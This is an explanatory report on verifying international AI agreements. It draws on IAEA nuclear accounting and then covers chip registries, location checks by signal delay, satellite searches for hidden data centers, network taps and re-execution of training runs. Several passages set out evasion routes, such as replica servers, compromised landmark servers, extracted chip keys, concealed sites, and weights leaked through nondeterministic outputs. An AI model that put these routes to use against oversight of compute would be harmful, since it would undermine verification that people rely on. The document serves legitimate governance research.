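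The IAEA could not meet the goal of one significant quantity at such plants, so it used the 3.29σ figure as a working target. It later dropped the target. In *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005), Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists suggests that dropping it could be a way of concealing how poorly the method performs.

Lyman also describes a fuel factory at Tokai in Japan that had accumulated a MUF of about 69 kg of plutonium by 1994. The operator believed the powder was stuck inside its equipment, but its instruments could measure such residue only to within about 15 percent, or 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out that enough plutonium for a bomb was missing. The agency asked the operator to cut the equipment open. The operator resisted until a campaign group made the dispute public, then spent $100 million on cleaning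 and replacing equipment. By November 1996 it had reduced the MUF to less than 10 kg.

At Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant, a broken pipe leaked dissolved fuel containing about 190 kg of plutonium. The plant's accountants noticed a discrepancy in March 2005, eight months after the leak began. They did better than the safety instruments, several of which were faulty, but European inspectors were supposed to be able to detect the loss of 8 kg within a month.

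### More frequent balances, seals and cameras

One remedy is to close the balance more often, so that less material passes through the plant between stocktakes. In the eight-tonne example, 154 kg passes through in a week. If the error is still 1 percent, σ falls to 1.5 kg and a sudden loss of about 5 kg becomes detectable. But emptying and measuring a large plant takes about a week, so operators cannot do it every week. Instead, they use near-real-time accountancy, which measures or estimates the material inside equipment while it runs. Those estimates add further errors.

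Testing more often also produces more false alarms. If each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, weekly tests would produce two or three a year. Kuperman and colleagues warn that operators who hear too many false alarms may ignore them or even switch the system off.

Slow theft is also hard to detect, because someone who removes 8 kg over a year takes about 150 grams a week, a tenth of the weekly error. Adding up the weekly results helps if the errors are random, because they partly cancel and the σ for the year is 11 kg. An error that repeats every week, such as one from a badly calibrated instrument, does not cancel and could add up to 80 kg.

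Seals and cameras help inspectors account for nuclear material without weighing it. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it cannot stop them. The simplest seals have unique markings and work only once. Electronic seals monitor a loop of optical fibre and record each time it opens. Cameras cover storage ponds and doorways, and radiation detectors register fuel that passes through a gate. If a seal is intact, inspectors don't need to measure the contents again, so they can count a sealed canister of powder as a single item.

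Seals and cameras work well in a storeroom but less well inside a reprocessing plant, which has too many pipes, valves and tanks to seal or film. They also don't measure how much material was there to begin with. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, inspectors have to measure the material to find out whether any is missing.

### Iraq and the undeclared programme

All these checks start from what the state has declared. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA regularly inspected its declared material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council discovered that Iraq had been secretly working on uranium enrichment for a bomb. Some of this work took place at the Tuwaitha complex, where the IAEA had been checking only the declared material.

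In 1993 the IAEA began Programme 93+2 to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. Some measures needed no new legal powers. For example, inspectors could swipe surfaces with clean cotton at places they already visited, and laboratories could examine single particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across to learn what kind of uranium people had handled there. Other measures needed the consent of each state, and these became the Additional Protocol of 1997.

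A state that accepts the protocol declares more of its nuclear activities, including its uranium mines. It also grants complementary access, which lets inspectors visit places beyond the usual measuring points to check for anything undeclared. Inspectors can take environmental samples at locations they specify, but sampling across a wide area needs further approval from the IAEA's board.

The Additional Protocol changed what the IAEA can conclude about a state. For a state with only a standard agreement, the agency reports that declared material remained in peaceful use. If the protocol is also in force and the agency finds no sign of undeclared material or activities after reviewing all available information, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. It first did so in 1999. According to Hiroshima for Peace, in the early 2020s 72 countries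 had the broader conclusion, another 60 had the protocol but were still under evaluation, and 45 had a standard agreement without the protocol.

The broader conclusion is a judgement based on finding no evidence, and the protocol does not guarantee that inspectors will find a hidden plant. Lyman reports that the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded this. Once the IAEA has drawn the conclusion, it may inspect some declared plants less closely, reasoning that a state without secret plants could not turn diverted material into a bomb. Kuperman and colleagues object that this requires great confidence that inspectors would find any secret plants, and assumes that no other country would process the material.

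### Iran after the inspectors lost access

Iran shows how quickly the accounts become less useful when inspectors cannot enter. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021, but inspectors continued to visit its declared plants until Israel, joined by the United States, bombed the plants in June 2025. The IAEA's last estimate, from 13 June, the day the attacks began, put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent at 440.9 kg. That stock contains roughly 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

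In its report of 1 September 2026, the IAEA said it could not establish the stock's current size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). The IAEA has an opening inventory for its equation but no figures for additions, removals or closing inventory. Its timeliness goal for such material was one month, but it has now lacked this information for about 18 months. EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reports that inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the quarter before the IAEA's board met in November 2026.

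The agency knows even less about a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. In November 2026 they still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access, as Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports. Iran answered that it could not discuss monitoring while it faced military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). Those threats were real, since a second war that began in February 2026 had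 also hit nuclear sites. Iranian officials had alleged as early as 2012 that saboteurs might have infiltrated the IAEA. An inspected party that expects an attack has reason to hide where its material is, whether or not it is building a bomb.

The lack of access is itself a warning, and the 2001 glossary lists denial of access as an example of an anomaly. But other governments cannot tell from it whether Iran has diverted anything. If inspectors return, they will have to locate and remeasure the material before resuming the accounts, and they may never be able to reconstruct everything that happened while they had no access.

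### Which tools carry over to AI

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for AI counterparts to 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. She assesses how technically difficult each counterpart would be, whether it would require cooperation between countries, who would want it, and how soon it could start. She discusses three in detail.

She rates a database of public information as highly feasible. The IAEA's system collects news reports, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard what it finds. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without anyone's permission. She gives voluntary reporting a medium rating. Some states send the IAEA more trade data than they have to, and AI companies already publish documents describing their models' abilities and risks. She gives a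 low rating to a compulsory inventory of the hardware in each data center, modelled on the list of nuclear material that states submit, because no international body has the power to demand one.

These ratings mainly reflect how soon each tool could be used, and the easiest tools give the weakest assurance against someone determined to cheat. A public database contains only what has leaked or been published by choice, and a company can omit anything from a voluntary report. A compulsory inventory gives inspectors a specific claim to check. All three would be more useful together. The IAEA likewise compares what states report with what inspectors find and what outsiders publish.

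Chips should be easier to account for than plutonium because they are separate items, like fuel assemblies. A chip balance (the subject of the next section) should therefore come to zero, without the 1 percent error that hampers accounting at Rokkasho. Seals, cameras, building plans and short-notice visits could also be adapted for an AI agreement with fairly modest changes. Experience with Iraq suggests that such an agreement would need something like complementary access from the start.

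The tools used to analyse nuclear material cannot show how an AI chip has been used. Enrichment changes the composition of uranium and can leave particles on nearby surfaces, but a forbidden training run leaves no such trace on a chip. Much of nuclear accounting is also designed to detect the removal of material, whereas a chip's owner can break the rules without moving the chip.

The closest nuclear parallel is a state that secretly makes plutonium in a declared reactor. At research reactors, the IAEA can measure the temperature and flow of the cooling water to calculate how much power the reactor has produced, and therefore the most plutonium it could have made. Inspectors could similarly measure a data center's electricity use to get a rough upper limit on its computation, but a permitted job and a forbidden one can use the same amount of power.

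## Accounting for every chip, declared or hidden

Counting chips is easier than weighing plutonium, but a count includes only known chips. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break an agreement must be monitored. Inspectors therefore have to keep monitored chips from being used for forbidden work (the subject of the next section), bring every newly made chip under monitoring, and find existing undeclared chips.

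Tracking new chips makes the search for hidden ones easier. If every chip made after an agreement begins goes to a monitored site, the hidden stock cannot grow, and inspectors can concentrate on chips that already existed. But Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that the proposals focus more on chips already under monitoring than on new or hidden ones.

### From the factory to the data center

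An AI chip begins as a die, a rectangle of circuits on a silicon wafer, usually made in a TSMC plant in Taiwan. Inspectors there could record how many wafers the plant processes for each design, how many dies pass testing and how many go to scrap. They would also have to watch workers destroy the scrap, because a plant could otherwise write off working dies as defective and sell them secretly.

Inspectors also need to know who the plant's real customers are. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC. Counting wafers would not have exposed this, since TSMC believed it was filling ordinary orders. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, now requires chip factories to report quarterly on some of the chip designers they work for.

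At the packaging plant, the die is joined to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Each model of chip takes a fixed number of stacks, so inspectors can compare the memory makers' deliveries with the number of finished chips. This second count does not depend on honest reporting by the first plant's operators. The finished chip has a serial number on the outside and, if it is an advanced model, a unique cryptographic key inside. Anyone can move a label to another chip, but copying the key is much harder.

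The serial number can then go into a registry, a central list of every chip with its owner and location. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include one. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes that the United States has no such registry and proposes that BIS create one. BIS holds licence applications and export filings, which show how many chips a customer has received over time but not how many it still has. Only foreign data centers that BIS has approved in advance must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

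Chips become hard to trace once they are sold. Customers may buy from Nvidia directly, from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, or through a distributor, which usually sells to a reseller. There are a few large distributors but many small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald suggest tracing a random sample of chips through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records to see whether the quantities and buyers match the export licence. They expect this to catch only cheats of low or moderate sophistication, because smugglers can forge papers and hide behind shell companies. Under current American rules, Nvidia is responsible for a resale only if it knew, or ignored signs, that the buyer planned to divert the chips.

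An international agreement could set stricter rules. In the regime that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, authorities would presume that any transfer to an unmonitored place is forbidden, and a factory would have to stop production if inspectors could not track its output. The small number of factories makes this feasible for now.

When the chip reaches its data center, inspectors compare its serial number with the registry and check a random sample of the racks. A visual check isn't enough. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. According to the indictment, which Avellar and Grunewald summarise, the men replaced the missing servers with non-working replicas that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Inspectors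 should therefore check who is showing them around, look for tampered labels, and switch equipment on. The strongest test is to have a running chip identify itself with its internal key.

Inspectors can also check chips without traveling, by picking serial numbers at random from the registry and asking owners to send in those chips within 24 to 48 hours. In the export control version, owners would send them to a nearby American embassy or consulate. The short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. Owners could probably cope with the disruption, because data centers already swap out faulty chips. A study cited by Avellar and Grunewald found that an American supercomputing center replaced about 0.45 percent of its 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips a year.

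The sampling formula from nuclear safeguards gives the number of requests that inspectors would need. If 100 chips are missing from a declared stock of 10,000, about 295 random requests have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. The same loss is much harder to find in a larger stock. With 10 million chips declared, a 95 percent chance would require about 30,000 requests if 1,000 chips were missing, or about 3,000 if 10,000 were missing.

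Experts disagree about whether to rely on chips sent by post. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method highly effective but warn that an owner could send a replica or a different chip with the right label. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) rejected it as not secure enough. They also rejected video inspections, in which an inspector directs staff as they carry a camera through a data center. AI can now generate convincing live video, so the inspector would have to make unpredictable requests, such as asking someone to hold up a code.

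### Locating a chip by signal delay

Inspectors can check the locations of a whole fleet of chips over the network, as often as they like, which is easier than having 30,000 chips mailed. The method depends on landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known locations. A landmark sends a short message to the chip, the chip signs a reply with its internal key, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. Satellite navigation would not work for this, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, because GPS signals are too weak to pass through the walls of a data center and are easy to fake.

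The delay sets a limit on the distance. If the signal travels at speed v and the round trip takes time t, the chip can be no farther away than

d = v × t / 2

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server within 1 millisecond is at most 100 km away, since the signal has to travel there and back. Suppose an owner says a chip is in Kuala Lumpur. If it replies to a server there within 3 milliseconds, it is within 300 km and cannot be in China. The round trip through fibre from Shanghai, roughly 3,700 km away, would take at least 37 milliseconds.

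In real networks, signals take indirect routes and wait in equipment along the way. These delays make a chip look farther away than it is, so a slow reply may come from a smuggled chip or from one at its declared location with a poor connection. Having several landmarks nearby reduces this problem. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, fewer than 500 landmarks would be enough for good accuracy worldwide.

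According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. At the speed of light in fibre, 32 km corresponds to only about 0.3 milliseconds of unexplained delay. This accuracy is enough to tell Malaysia from China, as export controls require, but not to reliably tell apart two data centers in the same industrial district. If an agreement assigned each chip to a particular monitored building, inspectors would still have to visit to confirm the building.

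A well-equipped cheat could get around the method. Location estimates assume a normal connection speed, so an owner with an unusually fast connection may make a chip seem closer than it is. An attacker could also take control of a landmark server. If someone extracted a chip's key, another device could answer in the chip's place. None of this is easy for thousands of chips at once, but a government has far more resources than a smuggling ring.

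The method has gaps even when nobody attacks it. A chip can't respond over the network until it is switched on, so inspectors learn nothing this way about chips in transit or storage. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong while Beijing decided whether to let them in. Older chips are another problem. Researchers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, but Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia supports the necessary identity check only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

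Cost is a smaller obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. Even the top figure would be less than a dollar a year for each of the world's AI chips. CSET's September 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips* calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Its researchers ran more than 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay did. They still recommend using both, with inspectors following up leads from the network. They also warn that the shortcomings of signal delay have received too little attention.

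CSET recommends that a single body be responsible for knowing where each chip belongs, even after several resales, and that an independent operator run the servers. Independence would matter even more in an agreement between rivals. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues" with its H20 chips (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). The regulator objected to alleged location tracking and remote shutdown. Beijing is therefore unlikely to accept a tracking system that an American company or agency runs alone. The two sides would probably need landmarks and software that both can inspect.

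### Smuggling and the American rules

American export controls are the nearest thing to a real test of chip tracking. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have kept getting around the rules. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. That is a small share of the world's supply, but it would be enough to build one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

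The estimate is very uncertain because researchers have to estimate how much smuggling nobody has discovered. Indictments and press investigations have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, but adding them up gives only a minimum. If half of all smuggling remains hidden, the true total is twice the known amount, and if 90 percent remains hidden, it is ten times as much. A treaty inspector looking for undeclared chips would have the same difficulty.

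C4ADS (2026), an American organisation that investigates illicit networks, found that chips were still reaching China by several routes, including purchases by universities and transit through Southeast Asia. It also traced the ownership of a company that had imported $4.6 billion worth of chips and was already under American scrutiny.

Congress has been considering a tracking requirement since May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version unanimously in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips, which could be signal-delay checks or periodic audits of the data center. The blogger Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" does not require surprise visits, so an owner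 might know when to have the right chips in place. Rehman has no legal training, but the point about surprise is sound, and nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for the same reason.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that it could meet them. Foster had nothing in writing, but Nvidia's later actions support his account. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its location tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool covered more than 100,000 chips at the time, and Nvidia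 gave no date for the requirement.

By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed on 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The text came out on 8 December. It includes language from all three bills (Hindustan Times, 2026, *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions*). It would require businesses to track their chips and would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The House had not yet voted on the bill. Existing rules allow sales of the older H200 to China case by case.

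The bill would also require a licence for remote access to AI chips. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia can use them without smuggling anything, and every location check will correctly show that the chips are in Malaysia. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the Commerce Department has already issued rules on remote access that affect Malaysia and Singapore.

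An agreement between governments would change the incentives around smuggled chips. Export controls give the chips' owners a strong reason to hide them, but an agreement would require China to declare them with its other chips. Declaring them would amount to admitting how they entered the country. The United States might have to promise not to prosecute the buyers or reclaim the chips. Otherwise, a large share of them would probably stay hidden.

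### The chip balance

A chip balance works much like the balance that nuclear inspectors calculate for uranium or plutonium:

produced − destroyed = located + unlocated

A chip counts as located only if inspectors know which building it is in. The table fills in the balance with Epoch AI estimates that Koopmanschap and Barten use. These cover frontier AI chips but not consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors.

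| Term | Chips | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Produced | 20.2 million | Epoch AI's estimate of the world total |
| Destroyed | 0 | No figure available, so set to zero |
| Located | about 3.0 million | The 15 percent in data centers that Epoch AI has catalogued |
| Unlocated | about 17.2 million | The remainder |

Most of the unlocated chips are not hidden. Epoch AI catalogued only large sites that it could confirm from permits, company documents and satellite images. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, and those companies know where their chips are. If their governments joined an agreement and required them to declare these locations, the located total could rise quickly.

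Another 4.5 million chips are harder to trace. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of them to China and 3.36 million to small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A million chips in one place would draw about a gigawatt, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, so a cheat would more likely spread them across many smaller sites.

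The limit is only as reliable as the figures behind it. A 5 percent error in the production estimate would add or remove a million chips, as many as the unexplained remainder. An owner on Epoch AI's list may also have resold chips without anyone noticing. And some chips have failed. If the supercomputing center's replacement rate of 0.45 percent applied everywhere, owners would retire about 90,000 chips each year. Unless inspectors see proof of destruction, an owner could report working chips as scrap and move them elsewhere.

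For chips made under the regime, inspectors would have a record of each one from the start. For older chips, they would have to reconstruct an opening inventory from sales records, owners' declarations and inspections. They would also need a separate balance for each chip model, since losing a thousand of the newest chips matters more than losing a thousand old ones.

Inspectors can check a declaration against this balance before visiting any site. Suppose factory and sales records show that 2 million chips went to companies in a country, and its government declares 1.6 million. The government then has to explain the other 400,000, for instance with export papers or proof of destruction. This puts some of the burden of proof on the government, but it doesn't show inspectors where to look for undeclared chips.

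### Finding a hidden data center

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which a data center has to remove. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Cooling it requires a row of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Satellites can photograph this equipment and detect its heat in infrared. Arms controllers count such satellites among a state's national technical means, the monitoring it can carry out without the other side's cooperation.

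Cooling equipment of this kind looks out of place on such a small building. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. As data centers shrink, they stop standing out, because small ones use the same cooling equipment as other businesses. The table is based on Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, except for the last column, which shows how long each site would need to perform 10^24 FLOP if its chips ran at 40 percent of their top speed. The draft treaty against premature superintelligence would limit a single training run to that amount.

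| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Similar buildings | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few of the same size | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or the ground | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Shops and small offices; the chips fit in a 12-metre container | 290 days |

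The best published evidence on satellite detection comes from a program Joshua Clymer released in 2025 that classifies sites as data centers or other buildings. It found every data center in his sample larger than 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to show where the method stops working, and intelligence agencies have better images and more analysts. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from the cooling equipment.

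A search of a whole country needs a low false alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. If a program checked a million buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have to rule out 1,000 innocent sites. They could narrow the list by comparing it with other evidence, such as electricity records.

A data center's power use hardly changes between day and night, while most offices and shops use far less at night. But aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States alone, the largest of which can draw 500 MW. Electricity records can therefore show that a building deserves a closer look, but rarely what is inside it.

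The number of candidates grows quickly as the threshold falls. A 2023 estimate found between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, though it probably missed some in China. The estimate for those above 0.1 MW was 10,000 to 30,000. A data center that small also resembles millions of ordinary businesses with refrigerators or telephone equipment. The draft treaty would require monitoring of clusters with more than 16 H100s. No search from outside could find all of those, so the rule would depend on tracing the chips.

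Other sensors help mainly when inspectors already suspect a site. Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures than satellites, including from the side, but they need permission to fly over the country. Instruments on the ground can pick up the vibration and noise of cooling machinery, which helps with underground sites, but someone has to place them nearby. Chips exchange enormous amounts of data during training, but nearly all of it stays inside the building, so intercepting internet traffic is of limited help.

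These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide a data center. A government that wanted to conceal one could generate its own electricity, build underground or inside another industrial plant, and disguise the heat and noise. Each precaution costs money and takes time, and some leave traces of their own. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable when nobody conceals them. They could not rule out that deliberate concealment would hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000, although one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They call this range very uncertain because little public research exists on concealment.

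A hidden site with 10,000 chips would exceed the draft treaty's training limit in three days. Inspectors who relied only on outside observation would therefore miss sites large enough to matter. Chip tracking partly makes up for this weakness, because a cheater first has to obtain the chips.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

People can reveal hidden chips that instruments fail to detect. Even chips in a disguised building need people to buy, install and repair them and to write the software that runs on them, and any of these people may decide to talk. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include protection for whistleblowers, and four include interviews or human intelligence. Two would also track where AI researchers work, since several leading researchers disappearing from public view at once could indicate a secret project.

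A secret site with a larger staff is much more likely to be reported. Suppose that each person who knows about the site independently has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is 64 percent with 50 people, but only 10 percent with five. The 2 percent is invented, and the real chance depends heavily on the country. A state that punishes informants and their families could keep even a large staff silent. The Soviet biological weapons programme had a large staff, yet it stayed mostly hidden until Vladimir Pasechnik defected. Promises to protect informants would therefore have to include a safe way to leave.

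Interviews are useful when inspectors can check the answers against other evidence, such as the registry and electricity records. An engineer can explain why a data center needed so much cooling, and a warehouse manager can say where a shipment went. To get honest answers, inspectors would need to speak to staff without a government minder in the room and be able to return with further questions.

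Export enforcement already depends on this kind of mixed evidence. According to Tavenner, BIS looks for smuggled chips using trade data, industry tips, company confessions, intelligence reports and visits to customers abroad. It aims to break up large smuggling rings, since nobody expects to stop every shipment. An AI agreement could adopt a similar aim if its threshold were high enough that a few hundred missing chips did not matter.

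Secret intelligence is harder to use in a dispute between governments. A state that reveals how it learned of a hidden site may lose the source, but if it withholds the evidence, others have little reason to believe the accusation. An inspection can resolve this by replacing the secret evidence with the inspectors' own findings. The agreement would have to let inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does on paper. The notice period should depend on the size of the suspected site. Nobody can dismantle a 10 MW data center overnight without leaving signs, but a truck can take away a container of 100 chips in an hour.

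## Checking what declared chips are used for

Unlike enriched uranium, an AI chip carries no lasting trace of its past work. Its memory holds the code, data and weights only until the next job overwrites them or someone cuts the power. An H100 that trained a forbidden model in March looks the same in April as one that answered customers' questions. Someone therefore has to record evidence while the computation runs, on equipment that belongs to the party being checked.

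### What the evidence has to show

Baker and colleagues set a subgoal for each of the four ways of cheating described earlier. Inspectors have to establish that:

- the operator produced its declared models and their outputs in the way it claims;
- the declared models, data and code have the required properties, such as a passing score on a safety test;
- declared work accounts for all the use of known data centers;
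- nobody has a hidden data center, or a scattered collection of chips, large enough to break the agreement.

Chip tracking and satellite searches address hidden sites. At declared sites, much of the verification problem is the same whatever the agreement's rules are, because inspectors must find out which models, data and code the operator used before they can test them.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features built into the chips, taps on the network that connects them, and analog sensors such as power meters. The other three, which rely on people, are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A complete version of any one layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat all of them. The layers that rely on people need little preparation, but Baker and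 colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical ones until engineers have done much more research and testing.

### Saved snapshots and re-execution

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit set out the scheme that many later proposals build on. It relies on training being a long chain of small steps, in each of which the chips use a batch of data to adjust the weights slightly. If a developer regularly saves a snapshot of the weights, along with the code and data used between snapshots, anyone with enough chips can load one snapshot, repeat the steps that followed, and check whether they arrive at the next.

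In Shavit's scheme, each chip occasionally logs a hash of the weights in its memory. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. It is easy to calculate, but nobody can recover the file from it or find a different file with the same hash. The owner keeps saved copies of the weights and the full training record. Inspectors pick chips at random, read their logs, and ask the owner to show which declared training run produced each hash. They then rerun a few segments of that run on computers they trust. A hash that fits no declared run is evidence of undeclared training.

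The sample can be small when the forbidden run is large. If a run occupies 1,000 of a cluster's 10,000 chips, a random sample of 29 chips has a 95 percent chance of including at least one that the run is using. Spot checks also make re-execution practical, since a trusted cluster a thousandth the size of the monitored one can repeat a thousandth of its work.

Re-running a declared computation can prove that it gives the declared result, but not that the chips' owner ran nothing else. To check for undeclared computation, Shavit's scheme relies on the chips' own logs, which the owner must be unable to alter. A dishonest owner might also design code or data so that the re-run segments look right even though the description of the run is false. Baker and colleagues list tests for this kind of spoofing among the unsolved research problems.

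### Recording the traffic

A network tap copies or fingerprints the data passing through a cable. Because it sits outside the chip, inspectors can add it to existing clusters. Tapping the cables between chips would give the most direct evidence of the computation, because those cables carry its intermediate results. But the volume of data is enormous, and any delay from the tap would slow the chips down. The cables that connect a data center to the outside world carry far less data, and much of it is requests and answers, which are easier to interpret.

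Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes how taps on the outside connections could work with re-execution. The taps send inspectors a hash of everything that passes, while the operator keeps the data. At any later time, inspectors can pick hashes at random and demand the matching data, which goes into a sealed set of computers inside the data center. These computers check the data against the hashes and rerun the declared model on the same request to see whether it gives the same answer. They also check that the work complies with the agreement, for example by confirming that the model is on an approved list. Inspectors can screen old records again when they have better software, so cheating that they miss at first could still be caught later.

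An operator that cannot produce data matching a hash fails the check outright. If the data match but the repeated computation gives a different answer, the operator may have lied about the model or its settings, or the hardware may have malfunctioned, so the parties have to investigate. Each side also has its own computer in the sealed set, and if the two computers produce different results, no result leaves the room until the parties find out why.

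Cankaya wants evidence that can identify every run of a model, because rules about which models people may use, and for what, require that much detail. He argues that a total count of training FLOP is too coarse to catch covert violations of such rules. Less detailed evidence would probably be enough to verify an agreement that limits only the size of training runs.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) presents the most detailed design for a tap. The design covers all input and output (I/O) of a cluster but not the traffic between chips. It is meant to keep the results of undeclared work from getting out. An operator could still train a forbidden model inside the data center but would find it very hard to remove the model unnoticed.

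Data travels over a network in small packets, and a cheat could hide a message in their timing or in header values that can vary freely. The proposed device overwrites those values, sends the packets on a fixed schedule, and then hashes their contents. Simple glass splitters give both sides a copy of the light signals that carry the hashes, so neither side has to trust the other's processors. If the operator misreports one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are.

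The largest remaining gap is that the AI's own answers can carry hidden information out. Chips round off numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and two honest runs of a model may not match exactly. If inspectors tolerate these differences, a cheat can encode information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token, the word fragment in which models read and write. A cluster of 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens each per second could therefore leak 40 megabits per second. At that rate, a cheat could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

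This worst case assumes the cheat controls every answer of a fully occupied cluster. Re-running the work exactly would close the gap. Cankaya and colleagues report that many systems already give bit-for-bit identical results if the hardware, software and grouping of requests are the same. The Chinese company DeepSeek has also released software that keeps results identical when the grouping changes. Inspectors would need the operator to log all these settings.

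Nobody had built the device when the paper appeared. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits per second, whereas a typical data center link carries 100 gigabits per second. They point to commercial equipment that does similar processing at full speed, and expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. They have not tested the design against an attacker. The design assumes that data can leave only through the monitored cables, so inspectors would have to rule out other routes, such as a hidden radio link.

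### Making the compute add up

Compute accounting is a way to check for undeclared work without identifying it. Since a chip can do only one job at a time, the declared jobs should add up to what the cluster could have done:

declared jobs = chips × top speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it reaches in practice. At 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform about 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days. If the operator declares jobs totalling only 7 × 10^24 FLOP, it has to explain the difference, for instance with records of repairs or idle time.

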